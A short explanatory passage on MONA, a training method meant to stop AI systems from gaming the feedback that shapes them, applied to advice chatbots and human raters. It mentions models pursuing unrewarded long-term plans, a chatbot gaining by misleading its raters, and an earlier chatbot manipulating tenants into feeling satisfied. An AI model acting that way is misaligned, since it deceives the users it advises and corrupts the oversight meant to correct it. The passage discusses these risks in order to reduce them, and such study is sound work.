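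Short-horizon training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model might pursue long-term plans that its training never directly rewarded, and they cite Richard Ngo, who had earlier criticized short-sighted training on similar grounds. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA for then-current systems, and AI agents have become much more capable since then.

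For chatbots that give advice, the two sides may be easier to reconcile. MONA rules out judging an action by its own observed consequences, but it lets overseers know how similar advice has turned out before. A company could show raters the results of past tenancy disputes, teach them which kinds of advice tend to fail, then ask them to judge new answers without seeing what follows. The raters' forecasts would improve, and the chatbot would gain nothing from influencing a particular tenant's later ratings. It could still gain by misleading the rater. Raters would also learn the wrong lesson if the past results included tenants whom an earlier chatbot had manipulated into feeling satisfied.
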